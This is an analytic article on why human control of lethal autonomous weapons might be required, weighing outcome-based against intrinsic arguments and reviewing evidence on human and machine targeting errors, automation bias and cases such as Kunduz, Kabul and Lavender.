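# Why require human control of lethal force: better outcomes or the value of a human decision

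## Human control of lethal force and the two kinds of reason for requiring it

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Armed forces have long used machines to steer, watch and aim. In an autonomous weapon, software also chooses which person or object to strike, and when. Many governments, humanitarian organisations and philosophers hold that a human should control any decision to kill, but they disagree about why. Some expect human control to prevent unlawful deaths. Others think that a killing decided by a machine is wrong even when the machine makes no mistake.

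States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty at the CCW's review conference in November 2026, which was enough to block it under the consensus rule. The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be legally binding. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". People still disagree about how much control is enough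 to be meaningful, partly because they want it for different reasons.

### The weapons and the forms of control

No definition of an autonomous weapon has full international agreement, but the leading ones are now similar. The US Department of Defense defines lethal autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ..." (directive quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2026). In its *Rolling text* (2025), the CCW's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, provisionally defined such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention.

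These definitions depend mainly on target selection. According to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, selection distinguishes autonomous weapons from decision-support tools, which inform a human's choice of target, and from weapons that deliver force to a target a human chose in advance. A program that gives an officer a list of recommended targets is therefore not an autonomous weapon, even if the officer accepts every recommendation.

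Earlier official definitions varied much more. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) compared twelve of them in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*. China's 2018 definition covered only weapons that could not be stopped once started, so it would exclude a weapon with a working off switch. Britain's covered only systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which Taddeo and Blanchard thought no existing or foreseeable system could do. A government can support a ban on weapons defined this narrowly without giving up any weapon it plans to build.

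Human control is a person's power to decide on, approve, limit or stop a use of force. In the strictest common form, the machine finds possible targets, but an operator must approve each strike. A weapon that always works this way is not autonomous in the sense above, because it never attacks without human intervention.

A looser form of control is supervision with a veto. The weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can call off the attack. Military writers call this having a human "on the loop", as opposed to "out of the loop". Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer who had earlier reported to the UN on unlawful killings by states, allows in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017) that a power to override the machine might be enough for meaningful control, provided that the power is real. An operator has no real power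 to override the weapon if the engagement ends before a person can take in what is happening.

A commander can also exercise control entirely in advance, by fixing the type of target, the area and the time within which the weapon may act. The Dutch government's definition, one of the twelve, describes such a weapon as one that engages targets matching predefined criteria after a human decides to deploy it. Narrower limits give the commander more control. On Heyns's analysis, a commander who sends the weapon to a place without civilians has already distinguished civilians from combatants by choosing the terrain. A commander who has it search a city for "fighters" for a week leaves nearly all of that task to the software.

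Requiring human control does not have to mean prohibiting every autonomous weapon. Heyns would permit those that remain under meaningful human control and prohibit the rest, which he calls fully autonomous.

### Distinction and proportionality in one attack

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Under its rule of distinction, attackers may target combatants and military objectives, but may target civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Its rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the civilian harm attackers expect is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. An attack that complies with both rules can therefore be lawful even if it kills civilians.

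Heyns gives an example that involves both rules. A senior enemy commander is in a building with a number of civilians and computers that hold his organisation's plans. Of the people inside, only the commander is a lawful target. An air force that destroys the building to kill him foresees the civilians' deaths, and whether it acts lawfully depends on his value as a target and the number of civilians. A weapon that could enter the building, recognise the commander and attack only him would spare the civilians and leave the computers intact for someone to read. Heyns thinks that using it could count as meaningful human control, because a human picked the specific target, the space is confined and the weapon strikes soon after its release. By the Lieber Institute's criterion, it is arguably not an autonomous weapon, since a human has chosen the target.

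The case becomes much harder if the weapon's orders are to attack any enemy fighter it finds inside. The software then has to distinguish fighters from armed policemen, the wounded and people trying to surrender. If the civilians have moved since the launch, the commander's earlier proportionality judgement may no longer hold, and nobody is there to make a new one.

### Control as a means and control as a part

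Suppose a rule requires an officer to approve each shot in that building. One reason for the rule is that the officer may notice that the "rocket launcher" on somebody's shoulder is a rolled-up carpet. This is an instrumental justification, which supports human control because of its results, in this case one fewer wrongful death. An intrinsic justification appeals to the value of the human decision itself, regardless of results. On this view, the decision is part of what makes a killing respectful of the person who dies, or legitimate as an act of the state.

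Philosophers use the word "intrinsic" for two different contrasts, which Christine Korsgaard distinguishes in *Two distinctions in goodness* (1996, first published in 1983). One is between final goods, which people value for their own sake, and instrumental goods, which they value as means. The other is between intrinsic goods, which have their goodness in themselves, and extrinsic goods, which get it from some other source. A thing can be both a final good and an extrinsic one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen may be good for its own sake, and not merely for writing with, yet its value comes from its history, and so from its relation to something else.

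A human decision to kill could matter for its own sake because of how it relates the soldier to the person targeted, or to the public in whose name the soldier fires. This is more plausible than the claim that a soldier's deliberation is good in isolation. In Korsgaard's terms, the decision would have final value with an extrinsic source. Calling that value "intrinsic" does no harm as long as nobody takes the word to mean that the decision would be good in any circumstances. This answers the objection that a soldier who shoots prisoners for sport also makes a human decision, and a worthless one. A defender of the intrinsic justification can agree and reply that the value was always conditional. The defender must then explain what sort of human decision has this value, and how often soldiers in real wars make decisions of that sort.

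Another ambiguity, in the word "intrinsic", causes more trouble in practice. People often use the word for any reason that isn't based on the number of deaths, which groups together two quite different relations between control and value. There are three relations to distinguish, including the instrumental one.

- Control can be a means to better outcomes, as when the officer spots the carpet.
- Control can be a means to a value other than outcomes, such as having someone answerable for a death.
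- Control can be part of what respect or legitimacy consists in.

The distinction between a means and a part is standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) describes it as the difference between instrumental and constitutive value. For example, giving you money may cause you pleasure, whereas your pleasure may constitute your happiness without causing it.

Answerability is the reason for human control that people most easily misclassify. The demand that there be a person to blame for a wrongful death may be a matter of principle, but the argument still treats control as a means of meeting that demand. Heyns reasons that responsibility presupposes some control, so where no human has meaningful control, it is hard to see how anyone can be responsible. If that is the whole reason for requiring control, it weakens once there is another way to make someone answerable.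 A legislature could, for instance, make the weapon's owner strictly liable, meaning liable for the harm whether or not the owner was at fault. There would then be someone to sue, but an owner who took every care would have done nothing blameworthy. How well strict liability substitutes for human control therefore depends on which kind of answerability the critic wanted.

If legitimate killing consists partly in a human judgement that this person may be killed, neither a machine's record of accuracy nor a compensation fund can replace that judgement. Similarly, a perfectly accurate opinion poll would name the same winner as an election, but she would not have been elected. The claim that human judgement is constitutive in this way is the strongest ground for human control, and also the hardest to establish. Human judgement has accompanied nearly every deliberate killing in history because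 there was no other way to do it. Defenders of the claim therefore have to show that the judgement is part of respect or legitimacy, and has not merely always accompanied them.

### Holding the results equal

Heyns divides the debate into two questions, which can be used to tell the two kinds of reason apart. The first, "Can they do it?", is whether autonomous weapons can follow the rules of distinction and proportionality at least as well as people do. The standard is comparative because soldiers often break the law of war too. Heyns suggests imagining a kind of Turing test in which experts look only at the outcomes of attacks and try to say whether humans or machines carried out each one. If machines consistently match or beat humans, he counts their targeting as proper. The second question, "Should they do it?", is whether machines should hold the power of life and death over people even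 then.

Some participants in the debate ask only whether autonomous weapons can target accurately, not whether they should be used to kill even if they can. Heyns calls objections based only on the first question pragmatic, because advances in technology could remove them. Those objections concern civilians, the wounded and others whom the law protects. The second question also concerns people whom the law allows an attacker to kill, and once targeting is accurate, the remaining complaint is mainly theirs. Suppose a missile would lawfully kill a commander in a building whether a human or an algorithm decided to launch it. Heyns asks whether, all else being equal, it matters ethically or legally that the algorithm made the decision.

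To apply the test to an argument for human control, we compare two attacks that kill the same people, one decided by a human and the other by a machine. Objections about outcomes disappear in this comparison, so any that remain are about something else. In the better-than-human case, autonomous weapons obey the law of war and spare civilians more reliably than soldiers do. If a human team would kill the commander and four civilians, and the machine would kill the commander and one civilian, insisting on the human team means three more civilians die. Anyone who insists on it has to say what justifies those deaths.

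If machines become better than humans at targeting, it matters how strong the remaining reason for human control is. An absolute constraint is a moral prohibition that no benefit can override. A pro tanto reason always counts for something, but stronger reasons can outweigh it. Someone who objects to machine killing on pro tanto grounds can therefore consistently accept it in this case, with regret. Heyns expects that if machines ever equal humans at targeting, they will soon surpass them. He accepts that a prohibition could then lead to more deaths, but still defends it, largely by appeal to human dignity.

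The test is easy to misapply. "Results" has to include more than the casualties of a single attack. Heyns himself worries that if machines do the killing, people will have less incentive to prevent wars from starting. That objection remains even if a human and a machine would get the same results in a particular raid, but it is still about consequences, and it would lapse if the number and length of wars were also equal. An objection can also be permanent and still be instrumental. The law's standard for proportionality refers to common sense and to what a reasonable commander would do, and some critics doubt that programmers will ever turn this into code. If they are right, there will always be an instrumental reason for human control over such judgements.

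Heyns's two questions also do not exactly match the two kinds of justification. He places legal accountability for mistakes under "can" and moral accountability for lawful killings under "should", but in both cases human control is a means of ensuring that someone is accountable. If an objection would still hold with equal casualties, it therefore also needs to be tested by asking whether it would hold if accountability were secured by other means.

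The better-than-human case is mainly useful for finding out what an argument depends on, and an invented case is enough for that. A sceptic could still distrust it because it is hypothetical, and Heyns has some sympathy with this attitude elsewhere. He rejects the "ticking bomb" argument for torture, in which torturing one prisoner would save many people, partly because it requires judging an abstract case with no real emergency behind it. The better-than-human case is just as abstract. But whether armies should field a given weapon is a separate question, which depends on how the weapon performs in practice.

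### Where the human belongs

The reason for requiring human control also determines what kind of control to require. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, argues that humans can control AI weapons in various ways, and that workable policy needs a careful taxonomy of them. Her 2023 work distinguishes five purposes that human control can serve, each of which gives the human a different role. The purposes are safety and precision, responsibility and accountability, morality and dignity, democratic engagement and consent, and institutional stability.

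If the purpose of human control is safety, the person belongs wherever their presence reduces errors most, which is an empirical question. That could be at the final decision, in a supervising role or only at the decision to deploy. Responsibility allows more choice about where to place the person. A state could assign it to a developer, a purchasing team or a commander, and even an arbitrary assignment can work if it is clear. Dignity is far more demanding because, on most accounts, it requires a person to be the last link in the chain of events before the killing and, in a meaningful sense, the immediate cause of the death. Democratic engagement calls for control by the people the system affects, who need to understand it well enough to consent or object. Institutional stability differs from the other purposes because it aims at public trust, which the mere appearance of control may be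 enough to produce.

The same design can sometimes satisfy both the safety and the dignity reasons for human control. When a ship's defences fire on incoming missiles, waiting for an operator to approve each shot could lose the ship, so it is safer to let the system fire without approval. Dignity is not at issue because the targets are not people. When the targets are people, the two reasons can conflict. Suppose trials showed that more civilians died when operators approved each strike than when commanders set narrow limits and let the weapon operate on its own within them. A designer who cared only about safety would restrict human control to the planning stage. A designer who accepted the usual account of dignity would have a reason to keep a human making the final decision, and would have to say how many additional deaths that reason could justify.

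## The argument that human control produces fewer unlawful killings

The most common argument for human control is that it prevents unlawful deaths. In steps, it runs as follows.

1. Armed forces should use force in whichever available way violates the law of war least.
2. Humans comply with the law of war better than machines do.
3. So humans must control the use of force.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The second is a factual claim, which could be true now but false in ten years, or true in a city but false at sea. Wherever it is false, the first premise is a reason to use the machine, and anyone who supported human control only because of this argument should oppose it. States may even have a legal duty to switch. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023), a professor of international law, points out that the First Additional Protocol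 to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to take "constant care" to spare civilians. He concludes that a state able to reduce civilian casualties by sending an autonomous weapon instead of soldiers would have to send it. Even Heyns raised the same possibility in a 2013 report to the UN.

The argument works best if a violation means any strike that hits people or objects the law protects, whether or not anyone is criminally to blame. A soldier who attacks a family's pickup in the honest belief that it is a tank has probably committed no war crime, but the family's deaths still count. Counting this way ignores cases in which a soldier spares an enemy he could lawfully have shot. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) bases an objection on the capacity for such restraint, and the objection is meant to hold even if machines follow the rules better than people.

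Critics of autonomous weapons have often stated the second premise in absolute terms. Schmitt and Thurnher, in *Out of the Loop* (2013), quote Human Rights Watch's view that fully autonomous weapons would be "unable to meet legal standards". Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban* (2022), summarise three reasons the roboticist Noel Sharkey has given for such pessimism. Sensors may establish that something is a human being, but not much else. The law has no definition of a civilian that a programmer could translate into code. And even with better sensors, machines would lack the common sense needed to apply the rule of distinction. These claims concern only machines, but the premise compares machines with humans, and Trabucco and Heller complain that the debate has mostly ignored how well soldiers do.

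### Arkin's case for machines

According to Trabucco and Heller, Ronald Arkin, also a roboticist, calls soldiers' record of compliance "dismal" and thinks that using machines that save innocent lives could be "a moral requirement". He has six reasons to expect machines to do better than soldiers.

- A machine has no instinct for self-preservation. It can hold its fire while it gathers more information, even if the enemy destroys it in the meantime, whereas a frightened soldier is likely to shoot first.
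- It feels no fear, hatred, exhaustion or stress, so it does not lash out after a friend's death.
- It is not prone to "scenario fulfilment", in which soldiers who expect a certain kind of enemy disregard whatever doesn't fit.
- Its sensors will eventually be far better than human eyes.
- It can combine information from more sources, and more quickly.
- Working alongside soldiers, it could report the violations they commit.

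Some of these reasons are compatible with leaving the decision to a person. Better sensors and faster processing can help a soldier who still decides whether to shoot, and an unarmed machine can report war crimes. The case for letting a machine decide rests mainly on its lack of fear, emotion and fixed expectations. The claim about expectations is the weakest, because software trained on past data can also misread situations that don't fit the patterns in that data.

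A weapon's lack of fear helps civilians only if the army lets it wait for a clearer view and accepts losing some expensive weapons that wait too long. Article 36's *War criminality* (2022) describes and rejects the argument that machines would solve the problem of war crimes because they are immune to panic, hate and rage. That argument does not account for atrocities that soldiers commit on orders, which a machine could also carry out without feeling hatred.

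### The soldier in the comparison

Heller's main complaint is that critics compare machines with an idealised human. This imagined soldier sees the situation accurately, reasons well about it, keeps fear and anger out of the decision and then acts on it. Heller argues that decades of psychological research show that no such person exists, least of all in combat.

Heller develops the point with an example from Human Rights Watch, in which a frightened mother runs after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Human Rights Watch expects a human soldier to understand the mother's fear and recognise the game, whereas a machine might detect only a person running towards it and two armed individuals. Heller thinks a machine could often tell a toy from a real gun, or interpret what the mother was shouting. But he concedes that a human would be better at recognising play if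 the guns look real and she shouts nothing that reveals that the children are playing.

Heller then makes the soldier a new recruit who hasn't slept for thirty-six hours, is terrified of dying and has recently watched a close friend die. Fighting is going on all around him, and the boys are fifteen. To spare them, he has to read the mother's expression correctly, see that the boys are playing, infer that they are no threat and lower his weapon before he fires in self-defence. Heller argues that soldiers may be able to understand such a scene but won't necessarily manage it under fire.

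This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that human understanding guarantees restraint, but it does not show that a machine would have spared the boys. The same limitation applies to the historical record that Trabucco and Heller cite. Friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles lost in the 1991 Gulf War. This shows that soldiers can misidentify vehicles on a large scale, but not how often a machine would have done so.

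### A standard relative to soldiers

Replying to his critics in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) describes the test as "strictly relational". A state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if the weapon can comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers would, and the state always bears the burden of proof. Heller does not claim that machines are already better than soldiers. He thinks they may pass the test soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps not for decades, or ever, in close fighting in dense cities.

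This standard sets no fixed limit on errors. A weapon that misidentified one target in ten would be acceptable where soldiers misidentified one in five, but not where they misidentified one in twenty. Success in one setting would not justify using the weapon in another. Until a state has proved that a weapon meets the standard, soldiers continue to do the work, so Heller can consistently oppose many weapons that armies might want to field today. If machines never meet the standard, he writes, he will join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

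Trabucco and Heller propose a way to compare how well machines and soldiers comply with the law. For each legal rule, researchers would list the mental tasks that compliance involves, measure how well machines and soldiers perform them, estimate how far each could improve, and identify the situations in which one does better. For example, to spare a civilian truck loaded with building supplies in an area where enemy forces operate, an attacker must recognise that it is a vehicle and not a gun emplacement, a truck and not a tank, civilian and not military, and carrying building supplies and not ammunition. A machine might be better at telling trucks from tanks but worse at working out what the truck is carrying.

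The standard does not specify which soldiers to use as the comparison. If a state may use its own, an army that trains its troops badly has an easier test to pass. The first premise of the original argument would rule this out, because training the troops properly is another available way to reduce violations of the law.

Heller also wants human control to come earlier. In his 2023 article, he prefers "meaningful human certification" to real-time supervision, because people supervising a weapon face much the same pressure and overload as soldiers. Before the fighting starts, when they have time to think and are not under fire, people select a lawful target or class of targets and verify that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers. Because all human control happens in advance, nobody reviews the individual strike.

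### Judgement, data and teams

The *Harvard National Security Journal* published two replies to Heller in 2025, along with his answer. Schwarz and Renic, who work on the ethics and politics of war, wrote one. The other, *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo 2025), is by an international lawyer.

Schwarz and Renic, like Bo, reply that following the law is not mainly a matter of recognising things correctly. Schwarz and Renic argue that the law of war was designed with human capacities and limitations in mind, so they see no need to idealise soldiers. They rest their case on "compatibility between flawed humans and flawed law". Bo argues that applying distinction and proportionality requires judgements about context and value, as well as classifying objects.

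Heller answers that his critics never explain why compliance always requires human judgement. He argues that the law mostly depends on what an attacker can see. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even if he has no intention of fighting, and a soldier who privately wants to surrender isn't protected until he raises his hands or shows a white flag. Heller thinks such rules suit machines, and that their simplicity also makes them easier for soldiers to follow.

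Heller is convincing on uniforms and white flags, but proportionality is more difficult. If a weapon kills a man it classified as a fighter, investigators can sometimes establish afterwards whether he was one, and so count the weapon's mistakes. They have no comparable fact to check when a commander weighs vital civilian infrastructure against one enemy tank and its crew of four. Heller accepts that machines will struggle with such judgements, but replies that soldiers are no better at them. But if nobody can tell whether soldiers or machines judge proportionality better, a state can't prove that its weapon does so at least as well as soldiers do. On Heller's own standard, that would confine autonomous weapons to cases where the judgement is easy. His examples of such cases include missile defence, an attack on a submarine with few or no civilians nearby, and a target so valuable that only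 massive civilian harm would be excessive.

Schwarz and Renic turn Heller's complaint around and accuse him of comparing real soldiers with an ideal machine. They note that developers often build and test autonomous systems on small, synthetic or unsuitable datasets, and that a slight change in conditions can disrupt the results. They also examine two accuracy figures that Heller uses. The first, a company's 94.78 per cent for recognising objects, comes from what Heller himself describes as a test on photos of consumer goods. The second, nearly 95 per cent for recognising certain weapons, comes from a promotional video for a product for detecting concealed weapons in places like shopping malls and hotels. Both figures are old, and AI has improved enormously since then, but a higher score in a mall would still not show how a weapon performs in battle, where people hide, wear camouflage and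 try to deceive it.

Heller replies that the same objection applies to soldiers. No training exercise can prepare them for every situation or make them truly fear for their lives, whereas a machine can train on far more situations and doesn't need training to cope with fear. He concludes that objections about data and testing make sense only if these problems are less serious for soldiers, which his critics haven't shown. It is fair to demand that evidence from someone who claims to know that soldiers will always be better. But the demand is hard to reconcile with his own rule about the burden of proof, under which missing evidence counts against the state that wants to field the weapon.

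Much military information is secret, and Bo asks how anyone can compare machine errors with human errors if there are no statistics on how often humans err in targeting. Heller points to psychological experiments and to records of how accurately soldiers shoot. These show that people make mistakes under stress, and roughly which kinds, but they don't provide the error rates that a comparison tied to a particular situation requires, such as the rate for infantry clearing a particular type of neighbourhood. If Heller is right about the standard and Bo is right about the statistics, in many situations no state can yet show that its weapon meets that standard.

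Bo's more basic objection is that humans and machines shouldn't be compared as alternatives, because armies mostly combine them. Her examples include Lavender and the Gospel, decision-support systems that Israel has used to generate targets. One source told *+972 Magazine* that personnel would normally spend about 20 seconds on each target Lavender marked, to make sure the target was male. People also build their own assumptions into such systems when they design them. Bo cites the assumption that somebody who regularly changes phone number is more likely to be a combatant. This complicates Heller's plan to put human decisions before the battle, because a calm designer with plenty of time can still build in a bad assumption.

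Heller accepts that teams of humans and machines deserve study, but notes that some states will use autonomous weapons as direct replacements for soldiers. He argues that whether a machine's advice helps or hinders is an empirical question, and that people can do harm by trusting accurate advice too little as well as by trusting bad advice too much. He concludes that "we want humans in the loop if we cannot trust autonomous weapons", and out of the loop if we can.

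### A veto and a substitute

Heller's rule is too simple, because the powers of a person added to a machine can vary widely. In an invented example, a machine nominates 1,000 targets, of which 950 are lawful and 50 are people the law protects. If the machine attacks every target, 50 of the strikes are wrongful.

Suppose the army adds a reviewer who can stop strikes but not order them. If the reviewer stops 20 per cent of the wrongful strikes and 10 per cent of the lawful ones, wrongful strikes fall from 50 to 40, and the army loses 95 lawful strikes. If the reviewer can also order strikes on people the machine did not target, and wrongly orders 20, wrongful strikes rise to 60.

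| Arrangement (invented figures) | Wrongful strikes | Lawful strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 50 | 950 |
| Machine and a reviewer who can only veto | 40 | 855 |
| Machine and a reviewer who can veto and add | 60 | 855, plus any lawful strikes the reviewer adds |

The reviewer in this example is not a better judge than the machine. Of the 105 strikes the reviewer stops, only 10 would have been wrongful. The veto still reduces wrongful strikes because stopping strikes from a fixed list of nominations cannot add a wrongful one. Even a reviewer who decided each nomination by coin toss would cut wrongful strikes to about 25, but would also stop about 475 lawful ones. A fall in wrongful strikes is therefore not evidence that the human is a better judge.

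Anyone who defends a veto on safety grounds has to show that the reduction in wrongful strikes outweighs the harm the veto causes. The 95 fighters who escape may go on to kill people, or the army may shell their positions instead. Assuming each wrongful strike kills one person, the veto fails as a safety measure if more than ten extra civilians die as a result. It also has to do better than the alternatives, such as setting the machine to nominate only the targets it classifies with the highest confidence.

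Commanders who rely on the reviewer may also let the machine nominate more targets. If it nominates 2,000 at the same error rate, 100 nominations will be wrong and the reviewer will approve 80 of them. This is a realistic worry. Schwarz and Renic cite a report that operators using systems of the kind developed in the US military's Project Maven could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds.

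The power to add targets needs a much stronger defence than the power to veto them. A reviewer who can add targets judges everyone the machine did not nominate, usually a far larger group than those it did, so even a very low error rate can cause serious harm. In a city of 100,000 civilians, a reviewer who misjudged only one in 5,000 would wrongly add 20 people, outweighing everything the veto achieved. Safety justifies giving a person this power only if that person chooses targets well enough to improve on the machine's choices.

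A human veto and human substitution therefore need separate defences. The case for substitution depends on the original argument's second premise, that humans comply better than machines. A veto can reduce wrongful strikes even if machines comply better, provided the reviewer stops enough of the machine's mistakes. Studies would need to measure how many mistakes real reviewers stop. The number could be close to zero because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

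## Evidence on whether human control reduces targeting errors

Whether a human reviewer makes strikes safer depends on how often people misidentify targets and how often they notice when a machine has misidentified one. Researchers have measured both, but mostly in experiments where nobody was in danger. The evidence from real wars consists largely of inquiries and press reports about strikes that went wrong, which are useful for learning how mistakes happen but much less useful for estimating how frequent they are.

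### People on their own

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They began with five practice rounds, with clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback. On average they got 2.65 right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report that 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right on the same task. None of the participants in either study were trained aircraft spotters, so the figures are a poor indication of how a specialist would do. But they show that the task is hard even for people who are calm and have a guide to the relevant features.

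Fear worsens decisions about whether to shoot. In *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012) had 36 police officers face suspects who either fired at them or surrendered. In the high-anxiety condition, where a device could shoot small plastic bullets at them, the officers shot surrendering suspects more often and fired faster and less accurately. The sample was small and consisted of police, but the law of war specifically prohibits shooting people who are surrendering, and the threat was far milder than combat.

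In 2006 the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team surveyed more than 1,700 soldiers and Marines in Iraq. About one in ten said they had mistreated civilians, which meant unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone or damaging property. Those who screened positive for a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to report this. The result fits Arkin's claim that stress and anger lead to violations, although the soldiers under most stress may also have had the most contact with civilians. The survey is weak evidence about targeting errors, because deliberate mistreatment is a different failure from misidentifying a target.

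Official inquiries into mistaken strikes provide more direct evidence. In October 2015, the crew of an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew was looking for a different building a few hundred metres away. According to the US military, the aircraft's targeting system first directed them to an open field, so they chose the nearest large building that matched a verbal description. The system later directed them to the correct building, but they kept relying on the description. The hospital was on a no-strike list that the crew did not have on board. US Central Command's investigation, released in 2016, attributed the strike to human errors compounded by process and equipment failures, and found that fatigue also contributed.

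In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The strike team had followed a white car for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing an attack. The US Air Force's inspector general attributed the mistake to execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law of war. The team missed a child who was visible on video about two minutes before the strike. They were in no danger and had far more time than a soldier in a firefight, so removing fear and haste would not have been enough to prevent the mistake.

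Kahn and colleagues mention an older case, the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 by the USS *Vincennes* in 1988. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. At Kunduz, people likewise overrode the gunship's system after it had found the right building. But inquiries follow disasters, and nobody investigates the occasions when a crew distrusted a bad coordinate and held its fire. A collection of inquiries will therefore make human judgement look worse than it is.

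### People checking a machine

After the practice rounds, Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment on advice. Each participant classified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was described as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was correct.

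Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, those who knew the least about AI switched in about 20 per cent of cases, those with some background in 25 per cent, and those with the most in 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

Half the advice was right, however, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The curve measures reliance on AI, and automation bias is only the unjustified part of that reliance. The study's appendix has a more informative result about people who had done badly during practice. When those with little background in AI switched to an AI's answer, only about half of the switches were improvements, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with a lot.

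In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues measured mistakes directly by comparing the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. They looked at the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer. When the AI's advice was wrong in these rounds, the cadets switched to it in about 8 per cent of cases and the public in about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores. The researchers suggest that military education may explain the gap, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers from one academy, and they took the survey three years after the public did.

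An army should not expect its own reviewers to do this well. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a list of targets sees the machine's answer first. The advice was also wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation errors when the machine was consistently accurate, as a good targeting system would be, presumably because they had stopped expecting mistakes. The stakes were also lower than in a real strike, since nobody died when a cadet misidentified an aircraft.

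Kahn and colleagues also report the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's correct advice. They estimate its rate at about 45 per cent for both groups and conclude that people reject correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice. The estimate is probably much too high. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, of which about 524 would have involved AI advice, since four of the nine experimental conditions did. The cadets' percentages are based on 516 rounds, so they seem to include nearly every round with AI advice, although the paper describes them as covering only rounds where the AI contradicted the cadet. If so, cadets who were right and kept their answer after learning that the AI agreed were counted as rejecting correct advice.

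Aversion can make a person and a machine together less accurate than the machine alone. Suppose a machine classifies 95 of 100 aircraft correctly and a reviewer, like the cadets in practice, classifies 77 correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree about roughly 26 aircraft, with the machine right about 22 of them and the reviewer right about 4. A reviewer who can't tell these cases apart and keeps their own answer in half of them will finish with about 14 errors, against 5 for the machine alone. To improve on the machine, the reviewer has to accept its answer in nearly all of the 22 cases and overrule it in a good share of the 4.

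*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were the better judges and to reduce accuracy when the AI was better. The experiments covered tasks such as diagnosing patients and detecting fakes, not combat. They also counted every error equally, so the result does not rule out that a human veto could reduce wrongful strikes while also blocking some lawful ones.

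Organisations, like individuals, can rely too much on automated systems. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile batteries killed three people in friendly aircraft. The automated system misidentified the aircraft, and established practice was to leave the system on its automatic settings. An operator who follows that practice is obeying orders, so training operators to be more sceptical would not fix the problem.

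### Gaza and Ukraine

Most of what the public knows about Israel's Lavender system comes from *+972 Magazine*'s 2024 investigation, which relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army approved its use after a manual check of a sample found it about 90 per cent accurate at identifying members of Hamas. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

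The investigation's figure of about 20 seconds for each approval is disputed. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants, described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by *The Washington Post*, think the accounts of seconds-long approvals were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

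The length of the review may matter less than what the officer checked. Confirming that the target was male would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a male civilian who shared a fighter's name or had inherited his phone. An officer could do this check perfectly and still miss most of the errors, even with 20 minutes instead of 20 seconds.

In Ukraine, automation has gone furthest in the last part of a drone's flight. With terminal guidance, an operator picks a target through the drone's camera and software steers the drone to it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Bondar, in a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote that this kind of autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Because a person has already chosen the target in these attacks, the improvement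 is not evidence that software could choose targets itself.

The Ukrainian drone companies interviewed for Livingstone (2026), *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, said they leave the decision to strike to a person. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs one of them, Aero Center, said an operator always gives the command, to protect civilians. He also said automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. This testimony comes from people who sell drones, and it includes no count of civilians spared. The camouflage problem makes the software miss targets, which is a military failure but doesn't kill civilians.

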